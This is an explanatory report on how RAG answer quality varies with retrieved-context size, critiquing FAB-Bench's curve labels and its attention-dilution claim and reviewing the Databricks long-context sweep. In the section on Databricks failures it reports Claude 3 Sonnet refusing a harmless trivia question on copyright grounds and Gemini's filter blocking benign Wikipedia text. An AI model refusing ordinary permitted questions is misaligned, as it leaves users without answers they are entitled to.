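# How answer quality changes as retrieved context grows, and whether attention dilution explains it

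## What does it mean to give a model more retrieved context?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. Companies use the method to get answers from material outside a model's training data, such as internal manuals or recent filings. These passages are the retrieved context, and the system's builder has to choose how much of it to supply.

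Builders measure retrieved context in tokens, the units of text a model reads. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* is that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words, though the count varies with the model and the language. Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can take in at once. Most systems stay well below that limit and set a token budget for retrieved text. Researchers have measured how answer quality changes as that budget grows from a few thousand tokens to tens of thousands, and they disagree about the causes.

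### One question through the pipeline

*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens and colleagues, 2024), a study from the software company Databricks, tested 20 models on 534 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set built on Wikipedia. One of the questions was "Who played Mrs Warboys in One Foot in the Grave", and the expected answer was Doreen Mantle.

Their pipeline first split the documents into chunks of 512 tokens. A new chunk started every 256 tokens, so neighbouring chunks shared half their text, and a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk would usually appear whole in the next. The articles averaged 11,354 tokens, or about 43 chunks each, and the whole collection came to more than 300,000 chunks.

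An embedding model, a network that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, then processed the question and every chunk. Passages with similar content get similar lists, so the system ranked the chunks by how close their lists were to the question's. A chunk about another character in the same sitcom may therefore rank near the top without containing the actress's name.

Leng and colleagues set aside 1,500 tokens for the instructions and the answer. The system then filled the rest of the token budget with chunks, starting with the highest-ranked. The table gives the number of chunks that fit, counting 500 words as a page.

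| Token budget | Chunks | Words, roughly | Pages, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 5 | 1,900 | 4 |
| 32K | 61 | 23,400 | 47 |
| 128K | 253 | 97,000 | 194 |

If no space were set aside, the figures would be 8, 64 and 256 chunks. The amount of distinct text can be much smaller than the page count suggests, because neighbouring chunks that overlap often rank together. Chunk sizes have not changed much since. *FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a test on semiconductor documents, also used 512-token chunks, with an overlap of 128 tokens.

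Finally, the chunks and the question went to the reader, the language model that writes the answer. The instructions for Natural Questions asked for a short phrase and warned that some passages might be irrelevant. For the Mrs Warboys question, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, refused, saying it would not reproduce copyrighted material, and offered a summary instead.

Retrieval was probably not the cause. Recall, the share of questions for which retrieval returns the text needed to answer them, was 0.845 on Natural Questions with one chunk and 0.992 with five. Leng and colleagues treat recall as the upper limit on a model's accuracy, which is correct if the model answers only from the retrieved documents. But their instructions for the other two test sets let the model use its own knowledge when no passage was relevant, so its accuracy there could in principle exceed recall.

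### Attention inside the reader

Readers are almost always transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer writes one token at a time. Before writing each token, it uses an operation called attention to draw information from the tokens already in its context, including the retrieved chunks.

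For the token at the current position the model computes a list of numbers called a query. For every token in view it computes two more, a key and a value. Multiplying the query with a key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token a score, which is high when the two match. (In practice the model also divides by a constant that keeps the scores in a reasonable range.) The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

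$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $a_i$ is its weight, and the denominator sums over every token in view. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model averages the values using these weights, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the average. Since the total is fixed at one, any weight an added token gains comes from the others. The argument about attention dilution, the fall in the evidence's share of the weight as other tokens are added, starts from this fact.

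Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which run the same computation in parallel, each with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token it writes. One head may put most of its weight on a matching name while another spreads its weight over the whole prompt.

Reporting "the attention on the evidence" therefore requires choosing heads. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, first ran each model on a short prompt and picked the eight heads that put the most weight on the evidence. In longer prompts, Liu summed each of these heads' attention weights from the last token of the question to the evidence tokens, then averaged the sums over the eight heads. The result is the attention share of the evidence. This measure is reasonable, but it would miss any head that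 starts to find the evidence only in long prompts. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not give for their commercial models.

### Scoring the answer

The oldest method is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as the reference answer, usually after standardizing capitals and punctuation. If the reference answer is "Doreen Mantle", then "The part went to Doreen Mantle" fails. A more lenient variant, F1, gives partial credit for shared words.

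Exact match and F1 are poorly suited to the output of current models. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people mark 1,288 answers from eight models and compared their marks with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. One model had no exact matches in the sample, often because the reference was a bare number, such as 93.5, and the model wrote 93.5%.

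Exact match can distort the trend in answer quality as context grows, which is a worse problem than a low score. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave reader models one to five documents, all of which supported the right answer. As documents were added, exact match and F1 drifted downward, while the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the responses held steady or rose. The answers had become longer, so a researcher using only exact match would have reported that extra context did harm.

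In most recent work, a second language model judges the answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reader's answer, and returns a verdict or a mark. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the best of three such judges reached a correlation of 0.85 with the human marks. Leng and colleagues used a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported that it agreed with human labellers 88.1% of the time.

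Agreement rates of that kind flatter the judge, because two markers who both pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The kappa for the Databricks judge was 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models and found how much the correction can take away. On a benchmark of human preferences between two chat answers, agreement of 79 to 85% shrank to kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. On a second benchmark, whose items have an objectively correct verdict, the spread was far wider: 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.31 for GPT-4o. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking one answer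 against a reference, so these figures do not transfer directly. They do suggest that the choice of judge matters a lot, and GPT-4.1-mini is the judge in *FAB-Bench*.

Judges also err in different directions. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, failed 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only about 3% of those they rejected. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 graded more leniently than people did, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2 against 1.24 from human raters. A reference answer helps, but a judge that relies on it inherits its gaps, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. Leng and colleagues give an example of a related problem, in which the reference contains more than the question asks for. Asked whether a certain storage feature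 works on streaming tables, the model correctly answered yes and explained the trade-off. The answer was marked as a failure because it did not name the feature's two components, although the recorded justification was that it was "mostly correct".

A judge that is equally harsh at every context length shifts the quality curve up or down without changing its shape. Errors that vary with context length can distort the shape, and the evidence for such errors is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content. Four strongly favoured the version with headings and bullet points over plain prose, and three favoured a padded version over a short one. Norman and colleagues tested ordinary answers rather than deliberately padded ones and found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict. If longer contexts lead a reader to write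 longer and more formatted answers, some judges may well reward that, and a sweep that does not report answer length cannot rule it out.

### Retrieval sweeps and fixed-evidence tests

Experiments on context length use two designs. In the first, a retrieval sweep, the researcher keeps the questions, retriever and reader the same and raises the token budget step by step. Leng and colleagues went from 2K to 128K tokens, and Qian and colleagues from 4K to 32K. A sweep is the right experiment for finding which budget works best for a given system.

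Raising the retrieval budget is a poor way to test whether length does harm, because it adds evidence and other text together. On FinanceBench, a Databricks test set of questions about company financial reports, going from 4K to 32K raised recall from 0.287 to 0.764, so almost half the questions gained evidence they had lacked. The same step added 56 chunks, most of which hold nothing useful for any one question. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points. The new evidence may have added 20 points and the irrelevant text had no effect, or the evidence may have added 35 and the irrelevant text taken away 15. The accuracy curve is identical in both cases, and a flat stretch is just as ambiguous.

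Other settings can also change with the context budget. Qian and colleagues capped answers at 1K tokens when the context was 4K and at 4K tokens once it reached 12K, so part of any gain in completeness could come from the higher limit on answer length.

Context-length sweeps are more informative once recall reaches its maximum. On Natural Questions, recall reaches 1.0 at 8K, so missing evidence cannot explain a fall in accuracy after that point. The fall could still come from lower-ranked chunks, which were retrieved because they resemble the question and may suggest a different answer, or from a change in where the evidence sits in the prompt.

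*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) adds reference points by running every question under four conditions: no evidence, the full set of documents, the retrieved chunks, and the evidence alone. If two systems both score 0.60 with documents, but one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50, the first has gained far more from the documents. The evidence-alone score shows how much a system could have gained. An improvement of 0.30 is three-quarters of the available gain if the evidence alone would have improved the score by 0.40, but less than half if it would have improved the score by 0.80.

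In a fixed-evidence test, the evidence stays the same and only the surrounding text grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this by inserting passages from essays between the evidence and the question. The paper justified this design on the grounds that earlier studies had often confused failure to find the relevant text with failure to solve the task using it. But the design still leaves open what the added text does, since, as Liu writes, length "never grows alone." Some filler is neutral, with no resemblance to the evidence, and some competes with it.

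Liu's experiment separates the effect of length from the effect of content. Each prompt hides one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the code. Prompts run from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At each length, Liu surrounds the sentence either with neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with competing statements that assign codes to other nouns and sometimes a different code to the river. The evidence, its position and the prompt length are the same in both versions, so a gap between them must come from the content of the filler, while a loss with neutral filler points to length. This control makes the test less realistic. The sentences are artificial, the five models in the main test have at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and real retrievers seldom return chunks as harmless as random numbers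 or as confusing as a page of rival codes.

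## What did the experiment that named the three patterns find?

Qian and colleagues at FutureFab.AI published FAB-Bench in May 2026 as a way for companies to test retrieval systems on their own technical documents. They also tested four models with increasing amounts of retrieved context. Scores rose a lot between 4K and 28K tokens, and two models' scores dropped at 32K. The team attributed the drop to attention dilution but did not measure attention. They labelled three of the resulting curves "logarithmic growth", "early saturation" and "cold-start dynamics", but these labels fit the published numbers poorly.

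### The questions, the models and the marks

The document collection consists of more than 150 conference papers on chip technology, more than 70 patents and a set of industry standards. A program assembled passages from these documents, and a language model wrote over 1,300 candidate questions that the passages could answer. The team kept 200. Of these, 59 ask for a single fact that is easy to overlook, 51 draw on different topics within one document, and 90 require a model to combine information from several documents. About half are closed questions, such as calculations and multiple choice, and the rest ask for explanations.

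The readers were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 versions of DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp and Qwen-Plus, and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an older model from the makers of Qwen-Plus. The scores below may not hold for newer models, which have since appeared in several of these families. Google's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists a Gemini 3.6 Flash, and OpenRouter's model catalogue, *Models*, lists a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October 2026.

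Each model ran inside AnythingLLM, an application for asking questions about one's own documents. Qian and colleagues set its context window to 11 sizes between 4K and 32K tokens. With Qwen-2.5-72B they used only four of those sizes but added 64K and 128K. They also raised the answer length limit, which is a separate setting in AnythingLLM.

GPT-4.1-mini then gave every answer six marks out of ten, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

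- factuality, or agreement with the sources
- completeness, or coverage of what the question requires
- technical depth
- relevance to the question
- context utilization, or how well the answer draws on the retrieved passages
- support quality, or how specific and accurate its evidence is

A model's score at each setting is the average of the six marks over the 200 questions, so a score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the answers were right.

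The marking scheme rewards explanation even when a question has a short answer. For closed questions, the completeness scale gives one or two points out of ten to a "minimal answer" that "lacks proper explanation", and nine or ten to a correct answer with full reasoning. A model that correctly answers only "true" would score badly. The score depends partly on how much a model writes, which matters when the limit on answer length changes.

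Chip experts rated a sample of the generated questions, but Qian and colleagues left comparing GPT-4.1-mini's marks with human marks for future work.

### The scores and the labels

| Context window | Answer limit | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Qwen-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1K | 0.619 | 0.689 | 0.474 | 0.594 |
| 8K | 2K | 0.656 | 0.717 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| 10K | 4K (Gemini 2K) | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.636 | – |
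| 12K | 4K | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.702 | – |
| 14K | 4K | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.721 | – |
| 16K | 4K | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.690 |
| 18K | 4K | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.769 | – |
| 20K | 4K | 0.849 | 0.812 | 0.802 | – |
| 24K | 4K | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.826 | – |
| 28K | 4K | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.876 | – |
| 32K | 4K | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| 64K | 6K | – | – | – | 0.795 |
| 128K | 8K | – | – | – | 0.805 |

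At 4K, the best model led the worst by 0.215. At 28K, the three main models were within 0.008 of each other, so the choice of model mattered far more when the window was small.

Qian and colleagues call DeepSeek's curve logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the context adds about the same gain. They report a fit of R² ≈ 0.91 and credit the model with filtering out noise, because its score never falls. Qwen-Plus starts highest and peaks at 28K, which they call early saturation. They attribute the high start to knowledge the model acquired in training. They call Gemini's curve an S-curve, with little gain from 4K to 8K and a rapid climb after about 12K, as if the model needed a critical mass of text before it could reason. They give Qwen-2.5-72B no label of its own, though it is the only model with a real plateau, with a score that barely changes between 32K and 128K.

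The team uses these labels to recommend models. It suggests Qwen-Plus for contexts below 14K, DeepSeek for complex reasoning above 16K, and Gemini for summarizing batches of documents at 20K to 28K.

### Checking the labels against the scores

The averages in the table are enough to test the labels. The calculations that follow use nothing else and are not part of FAB-Bench. A logarithmic curve has the form

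$$Q = a + b \log_2 C$$

where $Q$ is the score, $C$ is the context window and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. The least-squares method picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. R² is then the share of the variation in scores that the fitted curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. The last column gives the same statistic for a straight line, on which every extra thousand tokens adds the same gain.

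| Model | Label | Gain, 4K to 8K | Gain, 8K to 16K | Gain, 16K to 32K | R², logarithmic | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | logarithmic | 0.037 | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Plus | early saturation | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | cold start | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The R² of 0.91 for DeepSeek is correct, but it does not support the label. A straight line fits the same points equally well, and the logarithmic curve fits both of the other models better than it fits DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gains per doubling are also far from equal, with the second adding more than three times as much as the first.

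Gemini, the model labelled a cold start, has a nearly logarithmic curve, which means it comes closest to gaining equally each time the context doubles. Its score rose by 0.127 between 4K and 8K, the largest step in the sweep, which is hard to reconcile with the stagnation that Qian and colleagues describe over that range.

DeepSeek, however, does start cold. It gained about 0.008 for each extra thousand tokens between 4K and 10K, 0.018 between 10K and 20K, and 0.003 between 20K and 32K. This slow, fast, slow sequence is an S-curve. The errors of the logarithmic fit also match an S-curve, since the fit puts DeepSeek too low at 4K, too high from 8K to 14K, and too low again from 18K to 24K. Gemini's rates over the same three ranges were 0.027, 0.017 and 0.003, falling each time as expected on a logarithmic curve.

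The saturation label for Qwen-Plus is doubtful too. Saturation means that further context adds almost nothing, but Qwen-Plus's score rose by 0.062 between 20K and 28K, while DeepSeek's rose by only 0.019. Qian and colleagues say that Qwen-Plus reached 90% of its peak at about 16K and DeepSeek at 20K, but in their table DeepSeek passes 90% at 18K. The settings in this range are 2K apart, so the models differ by only one step, which is weak evidence for putting them in different classes.

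The explanation for Qwen-Plus's high starting score is also untested. The benchmark's designers wrote questions meant to be unanswerable from a model's own knowledge, so that knowledge is an odd explanation for the best score at 4K. Running the models with no documents would have settled the question. Qian and colleagues describe an opposite mode, which skips retrieval and puts the correct passages straight into the prompt, but they report no results from it.

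These results don't justify swapping DeepSeek's and Gemini's labels. Eleven points from one run are too few to establish a model's characteristic curve, and Gemini's early scores may reflect the limit on its answers more than the context.

### The limit on the answer

The limit on answer length rose with the context up to 12K, so the early gains came as longer answers were allowed, and the marking scheme favours full explanations.

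Gemini's two largest gains, 0.127 from 4K to 8K and 0.066 from 10K to 12K, came when its answer limit doubled. The 10K setting helps separate the effect of the answer limit from that of context size, because Qian and colleagues gave Gemini a limit of 2K tokens there and the other two models 4K. (Their description of the method gives 2K for all models at 10K, but their results tables do not match it.) The limit for DeepSeek and Qwen-Plus doubled between 8K and 10K, and their scores rose by only 0.013 and 0.028. A higher limit therefore seems to have done little for those two, and Gemini's gains need a separate explanation.

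One candidate is hidden reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash can write out a chain of reasoning, which Google calls thinking, before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the model does this by default and decides how much to think unless the developer sets the thinking budget to zero. Google documents a default ceiling of 8,192 tokens, twice the highest answer limit that Gemini had in FAB-Bench and eight times the lowest.

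Thinking counts against that limit. Google advises developers that less thinking "reserves more of the total token output limit for the actual response". In a log from *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a post on Google's developer forum, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, had a limit of 100 tokens, used 99 for thinking and returned an empty answer. The poster found the same behaviour through the OpenAI-compatible interface, the type of connection that Qian and colleagues used. A limit of 1,000 tokens is much less restrictive, but a model that uses 700 of them to think about a chip process has only about 225 words left for its answer.

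Gemini's marks at 4K are consistent with answers that were mostly accurate but cut short. Its factuality was 0.600, close to DeepSeek's 0.626, but its completeness was 0.399 against DeepSeek's 0.592, and its technical depth was 0.374 against 0.554. When the limit went from 1K to 2K, completeness rose by 0.164 and factuality by only 0.043. At 12K, the first setting at which both models had the 4K limit, Gemini and DeepSeek scored almost the same (0.702 and 0.698).

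This evidence is circumstantial. Qian and colleagues do not report whether thinking was on, and larger contexts may also have helped Gemini write fuller answers. The "cold start" pattern may have appeared because Gemini ran out of tokens before it finished answering. The logs would probably settle this, since Google's interface returns the number of thinking tokens and marks any answer that hit the limit. A rerun at 4K of context with a 4K answer limit would settle it directly.

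The sweep is cleaner from 12K to 32K because the answer limit stayed the same. Over that range DeepSeek gained 0.185, Gemini 0.134 and Qwen-Plus 0.102. These gains are large, and the answer limit cannot explain them.

### How much text reached the models?

AnythingLLM's documentation page *Using Documents in Chat* explains that the maximum number of context snippets, rather than the size of the context window, controls how many retrieved passages go to the model. The window only limits the total text, which also includes the instructions, the question and the conversation so far, and the application trims whatever would overflow it. The documentation recommends four to six snippets for most models.

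Qian and colleagues used four snippets, the default. According to AnythingLLM's *Text Splitting & Chunking*, a snippet is 1,000 characters by default, or about 250 tokens, so four hold about 1,000 tokens. If the team instead loaded the 512-token chunks it used to generate the questions, four would hold about 2,000. Either amount fits in a 4K window with 1K set aside for the answer, so with these settings a larger window would bring in no extra text.

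The scores are a reason not to take that literally. If the retrieved text and the answer limit had both stayed fixed from 12K upwards, the models would have received nearly the same prompts at every setting, and their scores should have varied only randomly. DeepSeek's scores rose at every step, so the amount of text probably did grow, perhaps because the team raised the number of snippets or loaded the documents in much longer segments. Four snippets would need about 7,000 tokens each to fill a 32K window with 4K reserved for the answer. AnythingLLM can also insert whole documents, a feature called pinning, which would fill a large window quickly.

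The horizontal axis of the sweep therefore shows the context size that was set, and the actual amount of text may have been well below it, especially at the largest settings. The system also discarded any snippet whose similarity to the question fell below 0.25, so it may have run out of acceptable passages. That could explain why Qwen-2.5-72B's line is flat from 32K to 128K, but the plateau could equally mean that the model already had all the evidence it could use.

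Qian and colleagues note that AnythingLLM returns the retrieved passages with each answer, so token counts for each setting should be easy to produce. They report neither token counts nor recall, so it is unclear how much new evidence each larger setting added.

Qian and colleagues also put the same 200 questions to three other retrieval products. RAGFlow averaged 0.545, MaxKB 0.574 and Metaso 0.666. MaxKB ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a close relative of the version that scored between 0.619 and 0.883 in AnythingLLM. The comparison has no stated context sizes, so it is not a controlled test of retrieval, but it suggests that the curves depend on the retriever and settings as well as the model.

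### Is the drop at 32K real?

Gemini's score falls from 0.876 to 0.836 between 28K and 32K, and Qwen-Plus's falls from 0.874 to 0.853. Qian and colleagues ran each setting once and report no confidence intervals. They say that more than 52,800 marks give the comparisons enough statistical power. Their tables account for 46,800, because Qwen-2.5-72B ran at six settings instead of eleven. The exact total hardly matters, because each setting has only 200 questions and the six marks on each answer are not independent.

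As a rough estimate, assuming the change in a question's score from one setting to the next has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average change over 200 questions has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.018. Gemini's drop would then be a little over two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real change, and Qwen-Plus's a little over one, which is weak evidence. The team could calculate the true standard deviation from its own records, and a smaller value would make both drops more convincing.

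Individual scores elsewhere in the sweep move by a couple of hundredths for no evident reason. Gemini's context utilization fell by 0.023 between 14K and 16K and then recovered. Qwen-2.5-72B's support quality dropped by 0.026 at 64K and recovered by 128K.

Both drops are also subject to a selection effect, because each starts from the model's highest score. In noisy data, the highest score is more likely than the others to be partly luck, so the next score will tend to be lower. Gemini's 28K score followed a jump of 0.050, its biggest after 12K. At 32K both models still scored higher than they had at 24K. If luck raised the 28K scores slightly, the underlying curves could be levelling off rather than falling.

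A real decline remains possible, especially for Gemini, whose scores fell on all six metrics. Sweeps of other models on other data provide evidence about how common such declines are.

### From falling marks to attention dilution

Qian and colleagues infer attention dilution from the way the six marks changed between 28K and 32K.

| Metric | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Qwen-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
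| Factuality | +0.012 | −0.011 | −0.032 |
| Technical depth | +0.027 | −0.020 | −0.043 |
| Completeness | +0.019 | −0.027 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | +0.007 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| Context utilization | −0.004 | −0.027 | −0.018 |
| Support quality | +0.030 | −0.026 | −0.051 |

Gemini's relevance and support quality fell most, while its context utilization fell least. They conclude that the model was still trying to use the longer context but got less out of it because its attention had scattered. They reason that context utilization would have fallen further if the system had cut off part of the text. DeepSeek's context utilization fell slightly while every other metric improved, and they interpret this as a sign that it picked out the good evidence and ignored the rest.

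The pattern does not hold for Qwen-Plus, the other model whose score fell. Its context utilization dropped as much as any other measure, and its relevance was among the least affected. The two declining models have nearly opposite profiles, although Qian and colleagues call the changes a consistent signature.

Even Gemini's profile has a simpler explanation: context utilization generally moves less than the other marks. Between 4K and 28K, Gemini's context utilization rose by 0.238 and its support quality by 0.502. A mark that rises about half as much on the way to the peak will probably also fall less afterwards, whatever causes the fall. The six marks are also closely correlated across all models and settings (0.90 to 0.99), which leaves little room for a distinctive pattern. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the high correlations but argue that the profile of marks is still informative for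 comparing models at the same setting.

The larger difficulty is that scores for finished answers cannot identify what happened inside the model, and observing attention dilution requires the attention weights. Answers would also become less relevant and worse supported if the extra passages contained competing answers and the model picked one. The judge may also have affected the scores. Its factuality scale compares the answer with the retrieved text, so GPT-4.1-mini presumably had more to read as the context grew, and its accuracy may have changed.

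In their abstract, Qian and colleagues call attention dilution "the primary mechanism" behind the decline. They are much more cautious in their discussion of the curves, where they write: "These interpretations remain hypotheses; definitive mechanistic attribution would require access to model internals". The cautious version is the better guide, because the results of the sweep are compatible with attention dilution but would look much the same if the cause were something else.

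### The etching question

One question from the benchmark shows how a model can answer incorrectly even when its context contains the answer. It concerns atomic layer etching, which removes material from a chip in extremely thin layers, in this case the metal ruthenium. A voltage, called the bias, drives charged particles onto the surface. The bias is 60 to 100 volts in the continuous variant of the process and 600 to 1,200 volts in the pulsed variant.

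The question was what voltage range is best for the pulsed variant, and whether its voltage, etch rate and synergy (roughly, how much the steps of the process gain from working together) are higher or lower than in the continuous variant. The context window was 18K, and the retrieved text mixed passages on both variants.

| | Voltage range | Compared with continuous | Factuality mark |
|---|---|---|---|
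| Correct answer | 600–1,200 V | higher | – |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 600–1,200 V | higher | 0.99 |
| Qwen-Plus | 50–150 V | lower | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10–50 V | lower | 0.17 |

All three models correctly answered that the pulsed process etches faster and has more synergy. Qwen-Plus and Gemini got the pulsed voltage wrong by roughly a factor of ten or more, and both said it was lower than in the continuous process. Qian and colleagues call the error "process variant confusion". That fits Qwen-Plus, whose range includes the continuous values. It fits Gemini less well, because its 10 to 50 volts matches neither variant, and the team describes that figure as a hallucination. The judge still gave Gemini 0.90 for context utilization, crediting it with good use of the passages even though it had drawn a false value from them.

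Qian and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success to its reasoning about how the pulses work. They suggest that a model reading such text must keep track of qualifying words, such as "pulsed", over long stretches. That tracking could depend on attention, but the obstacle here was two competing sets of similar numbers for two similar processes, which a much shorter prompt could also contain. The error also occurred at 18K, where the models' average scores were still well below their peaks and Qian and colleagues see no dilution. They do not report how Qwen-Plus and Gemini answered when the prompt held only the pulsed passage, so the continuous figures may not have misled those models.

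## Do other experiments show the same curves?

FAB-Bench covered only four models and 200 questions. Other experiments also find that answers improve as the context budget grows from a very small size. Their results differ from FAB-Bench's on how far the improvement continues, and from one another's on whether a decline follows.

### The Databricks sweep

The widest of these experiments is the 2024 sweep by Leng and colleagues. Besides Natural Questions, they used 139 technical questions about the Databricks platform and the 150 questions of FinanceBench. They tested 20 models at up to eight context sizes between 2K and 125K tokens, and tested Google's two Gemini 1.5 models at up to 2 million. They kept the answer limit at 1,024 tokens, which removes one of the problems with FAB-Bench. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

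The table gives the combined accuracy on the three test sets for nine of the models, at seven of the eight budgets.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 125K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.582 | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.506 | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.706 |
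| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.368 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.580 | 0.595 | 0.634 | 0.622 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.469 | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.645 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.432 | 0.587 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.631 | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.445 | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.594 | 0.587 | 0.426 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.547 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 0.485 | 0.383 | 0.150 |
| DBRX | 0.438 | 0.539 | 0.528 | 0.477 | 0.255 | – | – |

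Leng and colleagues conclude that most open models, whose weights anyone can download, handle retrieved text well only up to about 16K to 32K tokens. Scores mostly peaked at shorter lengths, and that range is closer to the point where the losses became large. DBRX, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B did best at 4K, Llama 3.1 70B at 8K and Llama 3.1 405B at 16K. Of the other two open models, Qwen 2 72B held its score to 64K, and Llama 3 70B kept improving to 125K. But the study lists Llama 3 70B with a window of only 8K tokens, so its scores beyond that length are hard to interpret.

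The study also lists seven commercial models that kept improving up to about 100K: o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of them got slightly worse before that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini peaked at 32K and had each lost 0.016 by 96K, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 0.041 over the same range. Both o1 models dropped by 0.06 or more at the final step, perhaps because the prompt nearly filled their 128K windows and left little room for the reasoning they do before answering.

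None of the 20 curves has a cold start. Every model gained more between 2K and 4K than at any later step, which is unsurprising because only one chunk fits in 2K. Later gains were small. Between 8K and 32K no model gained more than 0.045, whereas the three main models in FAB-Bench gained between 0.14 and 0.24. The grading may explain part of that difference, because the Databricks judge passed or failed each answer and did not reward fuller explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro comes closest to logarithmic growth between 4K and 64K, where successive doublings of the context added 0.040, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.039.

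### How the Databricks models failed

Leng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers of selected models into types, and the types differed from model to model. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on copyright grounds, as it did with the Mrs Warboys question, and refused more often at longer lengths. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's safety filter blocked more prompts as the context grew, in one case because it rated the Wikipedia text as possibly sexually explicit. Leng and colleagues left the blocked questions out of the accuracy score, so Gemini's flat line on Natural Questions is an average over fewer questions at longer lengths.

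Mixtral repeated the Chinese character for "dream" when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. DBRX tended to summarize the passages, especially above 16K tokens of context. Asked who scored the most goals at the 2014 World Cup, it described a table of World Cup goalscorers but did not name James Rodríguez, the correct answer.

These are not obviously failures of attention to the evidence. A refusal or a blocked prompt depends on what the added text contains and on how the developer trained the model or set the filter. Leng and colleagues suspect that developers did safety training mostly on short inputs, which made the trained behaviour unreliable on long ones. Dilution is a more plausible explanation for DBRX's summaries, but the diluted attention would be to the question rather than the evidence. In the Natural Questions prompt, the instructions and the question come before the retrieved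 text, so at 32K a model had to attend back across some 30,000 tokens to reach them. The prompts for the other two test sets put the question last.

Plain wrong answers were also common, and competing text seems to have caused several of them. GPT-4 credited "Once Upon a Dream", from the film *Maleficent*, to Ariana Grande and John Legend, who recorded the theme of a different Disney film. When asked for the latest winner of *America's Next Top Model*, Gemini 1.5 Pro named an earlier one.

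### The retriever changes the curve

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, varied both the retriever and the amount of retrieved text. The questions again came from Natural Questions, and the readers were Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The retrievers were e5, an embedding model, and BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Recall in the top 40 passages was 0.90 for e5 and 0.73 for BM25.

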